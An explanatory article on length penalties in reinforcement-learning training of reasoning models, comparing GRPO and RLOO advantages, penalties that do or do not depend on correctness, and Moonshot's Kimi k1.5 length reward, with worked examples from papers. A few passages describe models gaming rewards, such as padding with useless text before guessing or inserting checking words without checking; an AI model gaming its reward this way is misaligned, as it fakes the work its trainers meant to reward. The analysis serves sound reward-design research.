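# Length and efficiency penalties that depend on correctness in reasoning-model training

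## How reasoning models are rewarded, and where a length penalty enters

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Models trained this way tend to write too much, often using thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on a question that needs a few hundred. Since early 2025, many developers have therefore added a length term to the score. They disagree about whether that term should depend on the answer being correct, and the choice substantially affects what the model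 learns.

### Training from checked answers

One step of training starts from a question whose answer is known. The current model writes a group of responses to it, commonly 8 or 16, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. The responses differ because the model picks each token at random from a probability distribution. A checker then gives each response a 1 or a 0. For mathematics it usually compares the final answer with the reference answer, and for programming it runs the code against tests. It does not check the chain of thought.

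The update needs to know more than the raw score, because a 1 on a question the model always solves carries no news. So the trainer compares each response with the others in its group. The result is the response's advantage, written $A_i$, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The parameters then move in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q),$$

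where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y_i$ to question $q$. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, so a pointless detour inside a correct response receives the same encouragement as the step that solved the problem.

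Two ways of computing the advantage matter here. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the more common one, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2},$$

with $r_i$ the reward of response $i$ and $G$ the number of responses in the group. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* responses and does not divide:

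$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought RLOO into language-model training as a simpler alternative to methods that train a second network to predict rewards. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate of the update unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The RLOO advantage equals $\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\mu)$, so RLOO and GRPO advantages always have the same sign but differ in size. The textbook treats this difference as fairly minor and places the practical differences elsewhere, while Shen and colleagues identify the division by $\sigma$ as what sets GRPO apart. The division matters for length penalties because it can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage when all the rewards in a group are close together.

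If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and $\sigma$ is zero. *MGE-PO* (2026), which builds on GRPO, writes the formula with a small constant added to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing from that question on that step.

### Six responses to one question

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method of the same name, gives an example with six responses to one question. Three are right, including the longest, and three are wrong.

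| Response | Length in tokens | Checker | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| B | 2,500 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| C | 4,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| D | 2,800 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| E | 3,200 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| F | 3,800 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the GRPO advantages are $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ for correct responses and $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$ for incorrect ones. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation would give +0.91 and −0.91.) Under RLOO, two of the five responses other than A are correct, so A's advantage is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. Three of the five responses other than D are correct, so D's advantage is $0 - 3/5 = -0.6$.

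The advantages are ±1 only when half the group is right. In general, if $p$ is the solve rate, meaning the share of the group's responses that are correct, GRPO gives each right response $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If only one of six responses is right, it gets +2.24 and the five wrong ones get −0.45 each, so rare successes are strongly reinforced. The checker's exact reward values don't matter at this stage. Giving +1 for right and −0.5 for wrong leads to the same advantages, because the formula removes any shift or rescaling that applies to the whole group. The values do matter once the reward includes a length term, because the gap between the rewards for right and wrong responses then determines how much a given number of tokens counts.

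Length does not affect the values in the last two columns. Response C used twice as many tokens as A and received the same advantage. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that outcome rewards in general work this way, giving a correct answer the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. The paper regards this as the reason models drift towards long responses. That explanation seems incomplete, because equal rewards don't discourage length but don't encourage it either. The obvious candidate for what makes responses grow is that longer thinking is often more accurate.

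The usual GRPO objective also has a smaller effect on length, because it averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Response F's advantage of −1 is spread over 3,800 tokens and D's over 2,800, so each token of the longer wrong response is pushed down less. Plain GRPO is therefore not perfectly neutral about length, even though its reward does not depend on it.

### Overthinking and what it costs

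Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, define overthinking as the tendency to generate long and redundant text that raises the cost of running a model and makes it worse to use. A common example, which Li and colleagues repeat from earlier work, is that DeepSeek-R1 uses about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary language model needs about 10.

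In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overthinking in six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model wrote 16 chains of thought per question, averaging 8,281 tokens. The researchers then cut each chain of thought roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. The share of correct answers at each cut shows how accuracy changes as the chain of thought continues. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

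These figures are probably too high, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. Using only 4 answers per cut instead of 16 would have raised the share of late tokens to 74.7% and the drop to 11.1 points, so using more than 16 would presumably lower both. Finding the peak also requires already knowing the correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead uses the first step at which the model's provisional answer matches its final one, and finds that 41–52% of tokens come after that step across five models.

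These results don't justify cutting every chain of thought by about half. When Guan and colleagues made the models answer with no chain of thought, average accuracy was 36%, against 72% at the end of the full one. The harm from going on too long also varied widely by subject. On MATH500, a set of competition problems that these models mostly solve, 79% of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61% of tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Between two chains of thought by the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 points on average, so even a separate length target for each question would fit some attempts badly.

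Developers have three practical reasons to want shorter responses anyway. First, shorter responses reduce the computation needed for training. Each training step needs freshly written responses, and a group of 16 at the average length that Guan and colleagues found comes to about 132,000 tokens for a single question. Second, they reduce computation after deployment, when the model uses computing time on every token it writes for every user. Third, they reduce delay, because a model writes tokens one after another and the user waits for the chain of thought to finish before the answer arrives. Zhu and Li consider delay the most important factor in real use, but it depends heavily on the hardware, serving software and model size, so most studies report token counts instead.

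The bluntest way to shorten responses is to set a limit during training and count anything longer as wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. Accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark, fell more, from 28.9% to 24.8%, and to 19.2% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Much of the length could therefore be removed, but the rest helped the model solve hard problems.

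### Three ways to charge for length

A length penalty changes the reward $r_i$ before the group comparison and leaves the later steps unchanged. Liu and colleagues write most published designs in one form, as a correctness term plus a length term multiplied by a factor that determines when it applies. In some designs the length term applies to every response, and in others only to correct ones. In the formulas below, $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, $\ell$ is the response's length, and $k$ sets the penalty per token.

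An **unconditioned penalty** charges every response:

$$r = c - k\cdot \ell.$$

A **correct-only penalty** charges a response only if the checker accepts it:

$$r = c\cdot(1 - k\cdot \ell).$$

With a length penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.7 under both rules. A wrong response of the same length receives −0.3 under the first rule and 0 under the second. If it had stopped after 1,000 tokens, it would receive −0.1 under the first rule and still 0 under the second. The rules differ only in how they treat wrong responses, which matters for premature guessing, meaning answering while further thinking would still improve the chance of being right.

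A **two-sided length reward** uses one function of length for right responses and another for wrong ones:

$$r = c\cdot f(\ell) + (1-c)\cdot g(\ell).$$

Formally, this includes the other two as special cases, with $g(\ell) = -k\ell$ or $g(\ell) = 0$, but the name is useful for designs in which the two functions treat length differently. Usually $f$ falls as the response gets longer. The designs differ in $g$, which may fall, rise or stay flat over part of its range. Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an early and influential example of this family.

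Some papers describe the length term as a bonus for short responses instead of a penalty for long ones. Lee and colleagues test the reward $c + 0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)$, where $L$ is the maximum length allowed. Multiplied out, this is $1.3\,c\,(1 - 0.23\,\ell/L)$, a correct-only penalty scaled up by 1.3, and GRPO removes the scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. They compare it with $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, which penalizes length whether or not the response is correct. The hard limit that Liu and colleagues tried is also a correct-only penalty, because a correct response that exceeds the limit gets the same score as a wrong one, while a wrong response gets that score at any length.

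All three families are in use. Of the six published designs that Li and colleagues tabulate, two apply the length term to every response, three apply it only to right ones, and one uses separate curves for right and wrong responses. The designs also differ in whether they measure length against a fixed maximum, the other responses in the group, or a target. A few vary the length term by question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) applies a term proportional to length to both right and wrong responses. The term penalizes length on questions where short responses have been more accurate, rewards it where long ones have been, and is zero where the two have been equally accurate.

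In the simple formulas, every right response earns a higher reward than every wrong one as long as $k$ times the maximum length stays below 1. A right response can still be discouraged, because the update uses advantages, which depend on the group's average reward. Li and colleagues built the six-response example to show that a length term can leave response C, which is right but long, below that average.

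## Why penalising every answer for length rewards early guessing

A length penalty on every response lowers the reward for wrong responses too. On questions that a model mostly gets wrong, training can therefore raise the average reward just by making responses shorter, without improving the answers. Penalising only correct responses removes much of this incentive, but not all of it.

### When more thinking is worth its cost

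A simplified model makes the difference between the two penalties visible. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published result. Suppose that the chance of a right answer depends only on how long the model thinks before answering. Let $p(t)$ be that chance after $t$ thousand tokens, and $k$ the charge per thousand tokens. The average reward for stopping at $t$ is then

$$\text{unconditioned: } p(t) - kt, \qquad\qquad \text{correct-only: } p(t)\,(1-kt).$$

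*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the correct-only reward in the same form.

The unconditioned penalty grows by $k$ with every extra thousand tokens. The correct-only penalty applies only when the answer is right, so an extra thousand tokens adds $k\cdot p(t)$ on average. If $k = 0.05$ and the model has a 2% chance of being right, that average is 0.001, compared with 0.05 for the unconditioned penalty. This value of $k$ is realistic, since Lee and colleagues tested an unconditioned penalty of 0.3 over a maximum of 8,192 tokens, or about 0.037 per thousand.

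Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a hard open question correctly if it answers immediately, and a 40% chance if it thinks for 10,000 tokens first. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same amount of thinking raises its chance from 25% to 45%.

| Question | Penalty | Average reward for guessing at once | Average reward after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, open | Unconditioned | 0.02 | −0.10 |
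| Hard, open | Correct-only | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Four options | Unconditioned | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Four options | Correct-only | 0.25 | 0.225 |

On the open question, the unconditioned penalty favors guessing even though thinking makes a right answer 20 times as likely, while the correct-only penalty strongly favors thinking. On the multiple-choice question, both penalties favor guessing.

In general, thinking on from $s$ to $t$ thousand tokens raises the average reward if

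$$\text{unconditioned: } p(t) - p(s) > k\,(t-s), \qquad\qquad \text{correct-only: } \frac{p(t)}{p(s)} > \frac{1-ks}{1-kt},$$

as long as $kt$ stays below 1. An unconditioned penalty therefore compares the cost with the gain in percentage points, while a correct-only penalty compares it with the proportional gain. At $k = 0.05$, the first 10,000 tokens have to add 50 percentage points under the unconditioned penalty, but only have to double the chance of being right under the correct-only one.

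Under either penalty, the best policy is to stop before $p(t)$ stops rising, because near the peak another thousand tokens adds almost nothing to $p(t)$ but still increases the penalty. Any length penalty therefore causes some premature guessing, but the amount differs a lot between the two. If the chance of a correct answer on the open question rises evenly from 2% to 40%, it gains 3.8 points per thousand tokens. This is less than the unconditioned penalty of 5, so the best policy is to guess at once. Under the correct-only penalty, the best stopping point is about 9,700 tokens.

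*VERS* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's reasoning through its internal activations, gives some real figures for $p(t)$. On 387 questions, the model's provisional answer settled after a median of about 540 tokens. Accuracy was 49.4% when the model had to answer at that point, and 53.2% when it continued as usual for another 2,388 tokens. In the simplified model, those extra tokens increase the expected reward only if $k$ is below about 0.016 with an unconditioned penalty, or about 0.029 with a correct-only one. Both limits are lower than the 0.05 used above, so even a correct-only penalty of that size would favor stopping once the answer settles.

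When the researchers steered the model, however, it reached 53.0% with only 588 further tokens. At that length, continuing would be worthwhile at $k = 0.05$ under either penalty. The differences in accuracy are small and their error margins wide, but the example shows something the simplified model omits, which is that a length penalty can lead a model to raise its reward either by reasoning more compactly, as developers want, or by quitting. The reward alone does not determine which of these the model will learn first.

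Shorter responses can also be more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to prefer short responses and compared it with the original. Responses became shorter at every level of difficulty, while accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. Accuracy rose on questions that the original model solved between a quarter and half of the time. According to the paper, longer responses to these questions often added unnecessary steps that led the model away from a right answer. On such questions $p(t)$ falls after a certain point, so a length penalty pushes the model towards more accurate responses.

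### Questions that the model can guess

The multiple-choice example shows that penalising length only in correct answers can still favour guessing. Thinking remains worthwhile when a guess is rarely right, because a small absolute gain in accuracy is then a large proportional one. But a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so 10,000 tokens of thinking would have to raise the chance above 50% to be worthwhile. On a yes-or-no question, even perfect accuracy after 10,000 tokens would only match the average reward for a coin flip. More generally, if a guess is right with probability $g$, thinking for $t$ thousand tokens cannot earn a higher average reward than guessing once $g$ reaches $1-kt$.

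The best stopping point also depends on how the chance of a correct answer rises with length. If the chance on the four-option question rises evenly from 25% to 45%, the best stopping point under the correct-only penalty is 3,750 tokens, where the chance is 32.5%. If the chance stays at 25% until it jumps near the end, guessing immediately is best. The model would therefore lose the most accuracy on questions where partial work does not help.

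The formula in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) behaves in much the same way. It gives wrong responses 0 and right ones $1 + \alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the length in tokens. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the values used in the paper's plot, a right answer of 20 tokens receives 1.89 and one of 10,000 tokens receives 1.04. On the four-option question, the average reward is then 0.474 for the short guess and 0.468 for thinking. On a yes-or-no question, a model that thinks for 10,000 tokens would need to be right about 91% of the time to match the average reward of a 20-token random guess.

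Ling and colleagues would not have met this problem, because they trained on GSM8K, school word problems with numerical answers that are hard to guess. On GSM8K, their 7-billion-parameter model's token use fell from 1,629 to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 29% fewer tokens and its score rose from 54.7% to 55.7%. These results fit the calculation for open questions, but they don't rule out early guessing on multiple-choice questions.

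Models can stop reasoning on yes-or-no questions even without a length penalty. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Netflix data to make judgments such as whether a user's query is sensitive. The reward depended only on agreement with a human label. After about 70 training steps, response length dropped sharply. On the query task, it fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weighs the "yes" and "no" classes equally, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Dong and colleagues explain that direct answers improved faster than reasoned ones, so training reinforced the direct answers. A drop in length on guessable questions therefore does not by itself show that a length penalty caused it.

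They then tried to restore the reasoning by rewarding length. When the model lost reward for every token below a target, whether or not its answer was right, it wrote about 990 tokens of coherent but useless text and then guessed, scoring an F1 of 0.760. When it received a length bonus only for right answers, it wrote about 980 tokens and scored 0.851. The lengths are almost equal, so the higher score probably comes from making the length term depend on correctness. This is some evidence that doing so helps even on guessable questions, although the length term here favored longer responses.

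### Groups in which every response is wrong

The stopping calculation uses average rewards, whereas training uses advantages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation encourages early guessing in a second way. Suppose the model writes three wrong responses to a question, of 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens. Without a length term, their rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect. A length penalty applied regardless of correctness makes the rewards differ by length alone.

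| Length in tokens | GRPO advantage, $k = 0.05$ | GRPO advantage, $k = 0.005$ | RLOO advantage, $k = 0.05$ | RLOO advantage, $k = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.22 | +1.22 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,000 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −0.30 | −0.03 |

At $k = 0.05$ the rewards in the all-wrong group are −0.05, −0.25 and −0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.163, so the shortest response gets a GRPO advantage of $0.2/0.163 = 1.22$. Reducing $k$ tenfold leaves the advantages unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both shrink tenfold. Under RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages shrink with the penalty. With GRPO and no length term, a right response also gets an advantage of +1.22 when 40% of its group is right, so the length penalty reinforces the shortest wrong response as strongly as that right one.

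Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this cancellation for a bonus that rewards prediction. Wang trained agents to carry out household tasks in a text-based environment, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails and the bonus accounts for most of the differences in reward, its size cancels out. At each bonus weight Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agent's success rate ended at 1% or lower. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to that of an agent trained without the bonus. The experiment did not test length penalties, but it shows that a weak extra reward can dominate training in this way.

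Under a length penalty, the advantages of wrong responses do not shrink as the responses become similar in length. Wrong responses of 4,990, 5,000 and 5,010 tokens would still get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the model receives a full-sized update for an unimportant difference. Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that the advantages grow towards infinity as the lengths converge, but their own formula contradicts this. It gives two wrong responses of different lengths advantages of exactly +1 and −1, however close the lengths are. With $G$ responses, no GRPO advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 3.9 for a group of 16.

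All-wrong groups are common on the hard questions where more thinking would help. If each response has a 2% chance of being right, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no right response. If the chance is 40%, only about 1 group in 3,500 is entirely wrong. This can create a feedback loop in which shorter thinking lowers the solve rate on hard questions, which produces more all-wrong groups, where only length distinguishes the responses. The loop may partly explain why training with an unconditioned penalty collapsed in Lee and colleagues' comparison of 11 reward configurations. The pressure is milder in mixed groups, because the gap between right and wrong answers keeps the standard deviation at around 0.4 to 0.5. In mixed groups, unlike all-wrong ones, a smaller $k$ weakens the pressure.

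A correct-only penalty prevents the problem in all-wrong groups by giving every wrong response the same reward. A similar effect remains in groups where every response is right, which *APR* (2026) analyzes. The pressure to shorten is again independent of $k$ in these groups, but the model can at least already solve the question. *APR* proposes leaving out groups whose responses are all right or all wrong. The filter has to check correctness rather than whether rewards are equal, because the length term can make rewards unequal within such groups. Filtering may not be enough, since skipping all-fail groups only partly restored performance in Wang's experiments.

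### The same penalty on an early and a late checkpoint

The damage from an unconditioned penalty also depends on what the model can already do when the penalty starts. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small artificial task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The input is a list of 15 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A small model easily learns the task by multiplying one number at a time, but learning to answer in a single step is very hard, so an immediate answer has essentially a 50% chance of being correct.

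The researchers first trained a model from scratch to imitate examples. In 10% of them, all 15 steps of working came before the answer. Another 10% skipped every second step, leaving 8, and the remaining 80% gave only the answer. The researchers then took the checkpoints from 5,000 and 50,000 iterations and trained each further with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with the average. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus, in both cases, 0.4 times the response's length divided by 15.

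Without the length term, both checkpoints led to accurate models. The model trained from the early checkpoint wrote almost only full working, while the one trained from the late checkpoint used a mixture of full and shortened working. With the length term, the late checkpoint led to an accurate model with short outputs, but training from the early checkpoint failed. Tsilivis and colleagues explain that the early model had not yet learned the shortened working, so it had no shorter way to reach a correct answer.

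The reward formula shows how much this matters. The table assumes that working the model has learned always leads to a right answer, and that the early model's shortened working does so only half the time.

| Response | Tokens | Average reward, early checkpoint | Average reward, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate guess | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Shortened working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Full working | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

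Even at the early checkpoint, full working that is always correct beats guessing, so the stopping calculation alone does not predict the failure. But the penalty cuts this advantage from 0.50 to 0.13, and guessing becomes the better choice if full working is right less than 87% of the time, which is quite possible early in training. A penalty of the same size on correct answers only would lower this threshold just to 81%, because the task is so easy to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when to start a penalty than about which responses to penalise, and it supports waiting until accuracy is high.

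### Early answering in training runs from 2026

The clearest case of a model that stopped reasoning under an unconditioned penalty is in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that predicts an online shopper's next search query from recent activity. Its developers trained the same starting model with several reward designs. Because many queries can be reasonable, they replaced a right-or-wrong check with a graded quality score based partly on another language model's judgment.

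| Reward | Quality | Responses with visible reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 92.0% | 52 tokens |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
| Quality minus a charge on every response | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Charge only on good responses, above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |

At first the unconditioned penalty seemed to barely reduce quality. At one point in training, the model scored 72.8% on quality with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. With further training, the reasoning disappeared and quality fell below its starting level. The scores for separate aspects of quality suggest that the model had turned to guessing. Its queries scored higher for phrasing than those of the model trained on quality alone (0.81 against 0.76), but only about half as high for how well they fitted the shopper's behavior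 (0.39 against 0.76).

The design in the last row of the table avoided this. It penalised only responses above a quality threshold, and only for tokens beyond the budget, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. Reasoning of about 60 tokens is also far shorter than the chains of thought that models write for hard mathematics.

Evidence from mathematics is less direct. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models with several kinds and strengths of length control, then sampled many answers to each test question. On MATH-500, two of their three models gave more varied answers to the same question when trained for the shortest lengths than for intermediate ones, and their most common answer was right less often. Nohara and colleagues conclude that these models answer before they have converged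 on a dominant answer. The strongly penalized versions of one model also did worse when every version had the same computing time, even though they completed more training steps in that time, so too little training does not explain the result.

Accuracy fell most on hard questions. On AIME 2025, it rose steadily with average response length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for another. Moderate penalties could still help. On AIME 2024, the second model scored 24.7% with a moderate penalty and about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% with no penalty and more than 12,000 tokens. The study's methods included penalties applied only to correct responses as well as one applied to every response, so its results don't show that early answering comes only from penalties that ignore correctness.

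## Kimi k1.5: a length reward that treats right and wrong answers differently

One of the first widely copied length rewards comes from Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, a model for text and images that matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses grew longer and more accurate during reinforcement learning. Length grew fastest on the harder benchmarks, so at least some of the extra thinking was probably useful. Moonshot still wanted to slow this growth to save computation and because people often dislike long chains of thought.

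### The formula

The length reward compares each response with the others in its group. Let $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ be the shortest and longest lengths among all the responses to a question, right or wrong. Then response $i$ gets

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

which is +0.5 for the shortest response, −0.5 for the longest, and 0 for one exactly halfway between them. A right response receives $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong one receives $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is 0 for all of them. The trainer multiplies the length reward by a weight $w$ and adds it to the reward for correctness. Moonshot did not disclose the weight.

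Later papers often describe this design inaccurately. *Think Dense, Not Long* cites Kimi k1.5 in connection with a correct-only formula, in which every wrong response scores 0. In Kimi k1.5, only wrong responses up to the midpoint score 0, and longer ones lose exactly as much as right responses of the same length. Liu and colleagues are more accurate in writing that the design encourages all responses to be shorter, but this is too broad, since a wrong response below the midpoint gains nothing from being shorter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes both cases correctly.

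The rule is really a mixture of the two simpler penalties. If a response has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$\text{shorter half: } p\,(1 + w\lambda), \qquad\qquad \text{longer half: } p + w\lambda.$$

The length term depends on correctness only for responses in the shorter half of the group's length range, where it works like a correct-only penalty. Responses in the longer half get the same term whether they are right or wrong, as they would under a penalty that ignores correctness.

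This matters for the hard open question used earlier, where an immediate guess is right 2% of the time and a 10,000-token attempt is right 40% of the time. Suppose the guess is the shortest response in its group and the long attempt is the longest. At $w = 1$, the average reward is $0.02 \times 1.5 = 0.03$ for the guess and $0.40 - 0.5 = -0.10$ for the long attempt, so the reward favors guessing. If wrong responses got no length term, the long attempt would average $0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, well above the guess. With Moonshot's rule, the long attempt has the higher average reward only if $w$ is below about 0.75.

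### The six responses again

The table shows the rule applied, with a weight of 1, to the six responses from Li and colleagues' example. The shortest has 2,000 tokens and the longest 4,000, so the midpoint is 3,000.

| Response | Length in tokens | Checker | Length reward | Total reward | Total minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.04 |
| B | 2,500 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.25 | +0.79 |
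| C | 4,000 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.04 |
| D | 2,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| E | 3,200 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.56 |
| F | 3,800 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.86 |

For response D, $\lambda$ is +0.1, but the minimum changes this to 0. The group's mean reward is 0.458. Response C, which is right but long, scores just above the mean, so training still makes it slightly more likely. Without the length term, C would have been 0.5 above the mean, so the term removes more than 90% of that margin.

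The penalty on wrong responses keeps C above the mean. If E and F had received 0, the mean would have been 0.542 and C would have fallen below it. Penalizing long wrong responses therefore lowers the average against which long right responses are compared, a benefit that critics tend not to mention. The margin is small, though, and C would fall below the mean at any weight above about 1.09, even with the penalty.

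### Long wrong answers in an all-wrong group

When every response in the group is wrong, the length penalty has no such benefit. Suppose three wrong responses have 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their values of $\lambda$ are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so at a weight of 1 their rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5, with a mean of −0.167. The first two responses are 0.167 above the mean and become more likely, while the longest is 0.333 below it and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to avoid its longest attempts on questions it cannot yet solve.

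This penalty is milder than an unconditioned one, which would also score the 2,000-token response above the 3,000-token one. Moonshot's update weakens it further because, like RLOO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller weight produces smaller advantages. At a weight of 0.1, the three advantages would be +0.017, +0.017 and −0.033. With the same reward, GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, would give +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 at every weight.

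*REA-RL* (2025) removes the length penalty on wrong responses by setting their length reward to 0, on the grounds that hard questions often need more reasoning. It also adds a term to keep the model from shortening its responses by no longer checking its work. This term lowers the reward of responses in the lowest 20% by density of words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check". A model could presumably avoid this penalty by adding the words without doing any checking.

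### Measuring length against the group

With a fixed penalty per token, the total penalty is larger on hard questions, which need longer responses. Moonshot's formula instead compares a response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same question, so a 10,000-token response can earn a bonus if the others used 12,000.

The drawback is that the penalty per token depends on how much the lengths in a group vary. The longest response always receives $w$ less than the shortest, however far apart they are. At a weight of 1, that is a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens if the lengths span 10,000 tokens, and 0.5 per thousand if they span 2,000. Two right responses of 3,000 and 3,001 tokens would receive +0.5 and −0.5.

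The penalty for each extra token can therefore rise as training makes responses more similar in length. The next table shows this for the hard open question, assuming that the chance of being right rises linearly with length and that the weight is 1.

| Response length in tokens | Chance of being right | Average reward if the group spans 0 to 10,000 tokens | Average reward if the group spans 4,000 to 6,000 tokens |
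|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03 | |
| 4,000 | 17.2% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 6,000 | 24.8% | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 40% | −0.10 | |

In the widely spread group, the best length is the midpoint, 5,000 tokens. Once the model's responses cluster around that length, the best choice is the shortest response in the cluster, and this remains true as the cluster moves to shorter lengths. With a lower weight, the responses have to be closer together before this happens, but there is no length at which the formula stops favoring shorter ones. A developer would have to stop training or rely on the correctness reward to keep responses from getting even shorter.

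Outliers cause the opposite problem. If three right responses have 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens and a fourth has 16,000, the first three receive +0.50, +0.47 and +0.43, so the formula hardly distinguishes a response from one twice as long. *ERR+* (2026) keeps Moonshot's treatment of right and wrong responses but changes the measure of length. It counts how many standard deviations a response is above or below the group's mean length, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. This limits how much reward a single extreme response can lose. But the extreme response also inflates the standard deviation, so differences among the others still shrink, especially in small groups.

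### A delayed start and a separate shortening phase

Moonshot started training without the length reward, then added it and kept it constant until the end, because preliminary experiments had shown that it could slow early training. Moonshot calls this a gradual warm-up, although the reward is introduced in a single step.

They also used the reward in a second phase, called long2short, whose purpose was to produce a model that answers well with far fewer tokens. They started it from a checkpoint that had a good balance of accuracy and length. The phase combined the length reward with a much lower limit on how long a response could be. They compared this with three cheaper ways of shortening responses:

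- Model merging averages the parameters of the long-thinking model with those of a model that writes short responses, without further training.
- Shortest-correct sampling, which Moonshot calls shortest rejection sampling, draws eight responses per question and trains the model to imitate the shortest right one.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not. The preferred response was the shortest right one. The other was either a longer wrong response or a right response at least 1.5 times as long.

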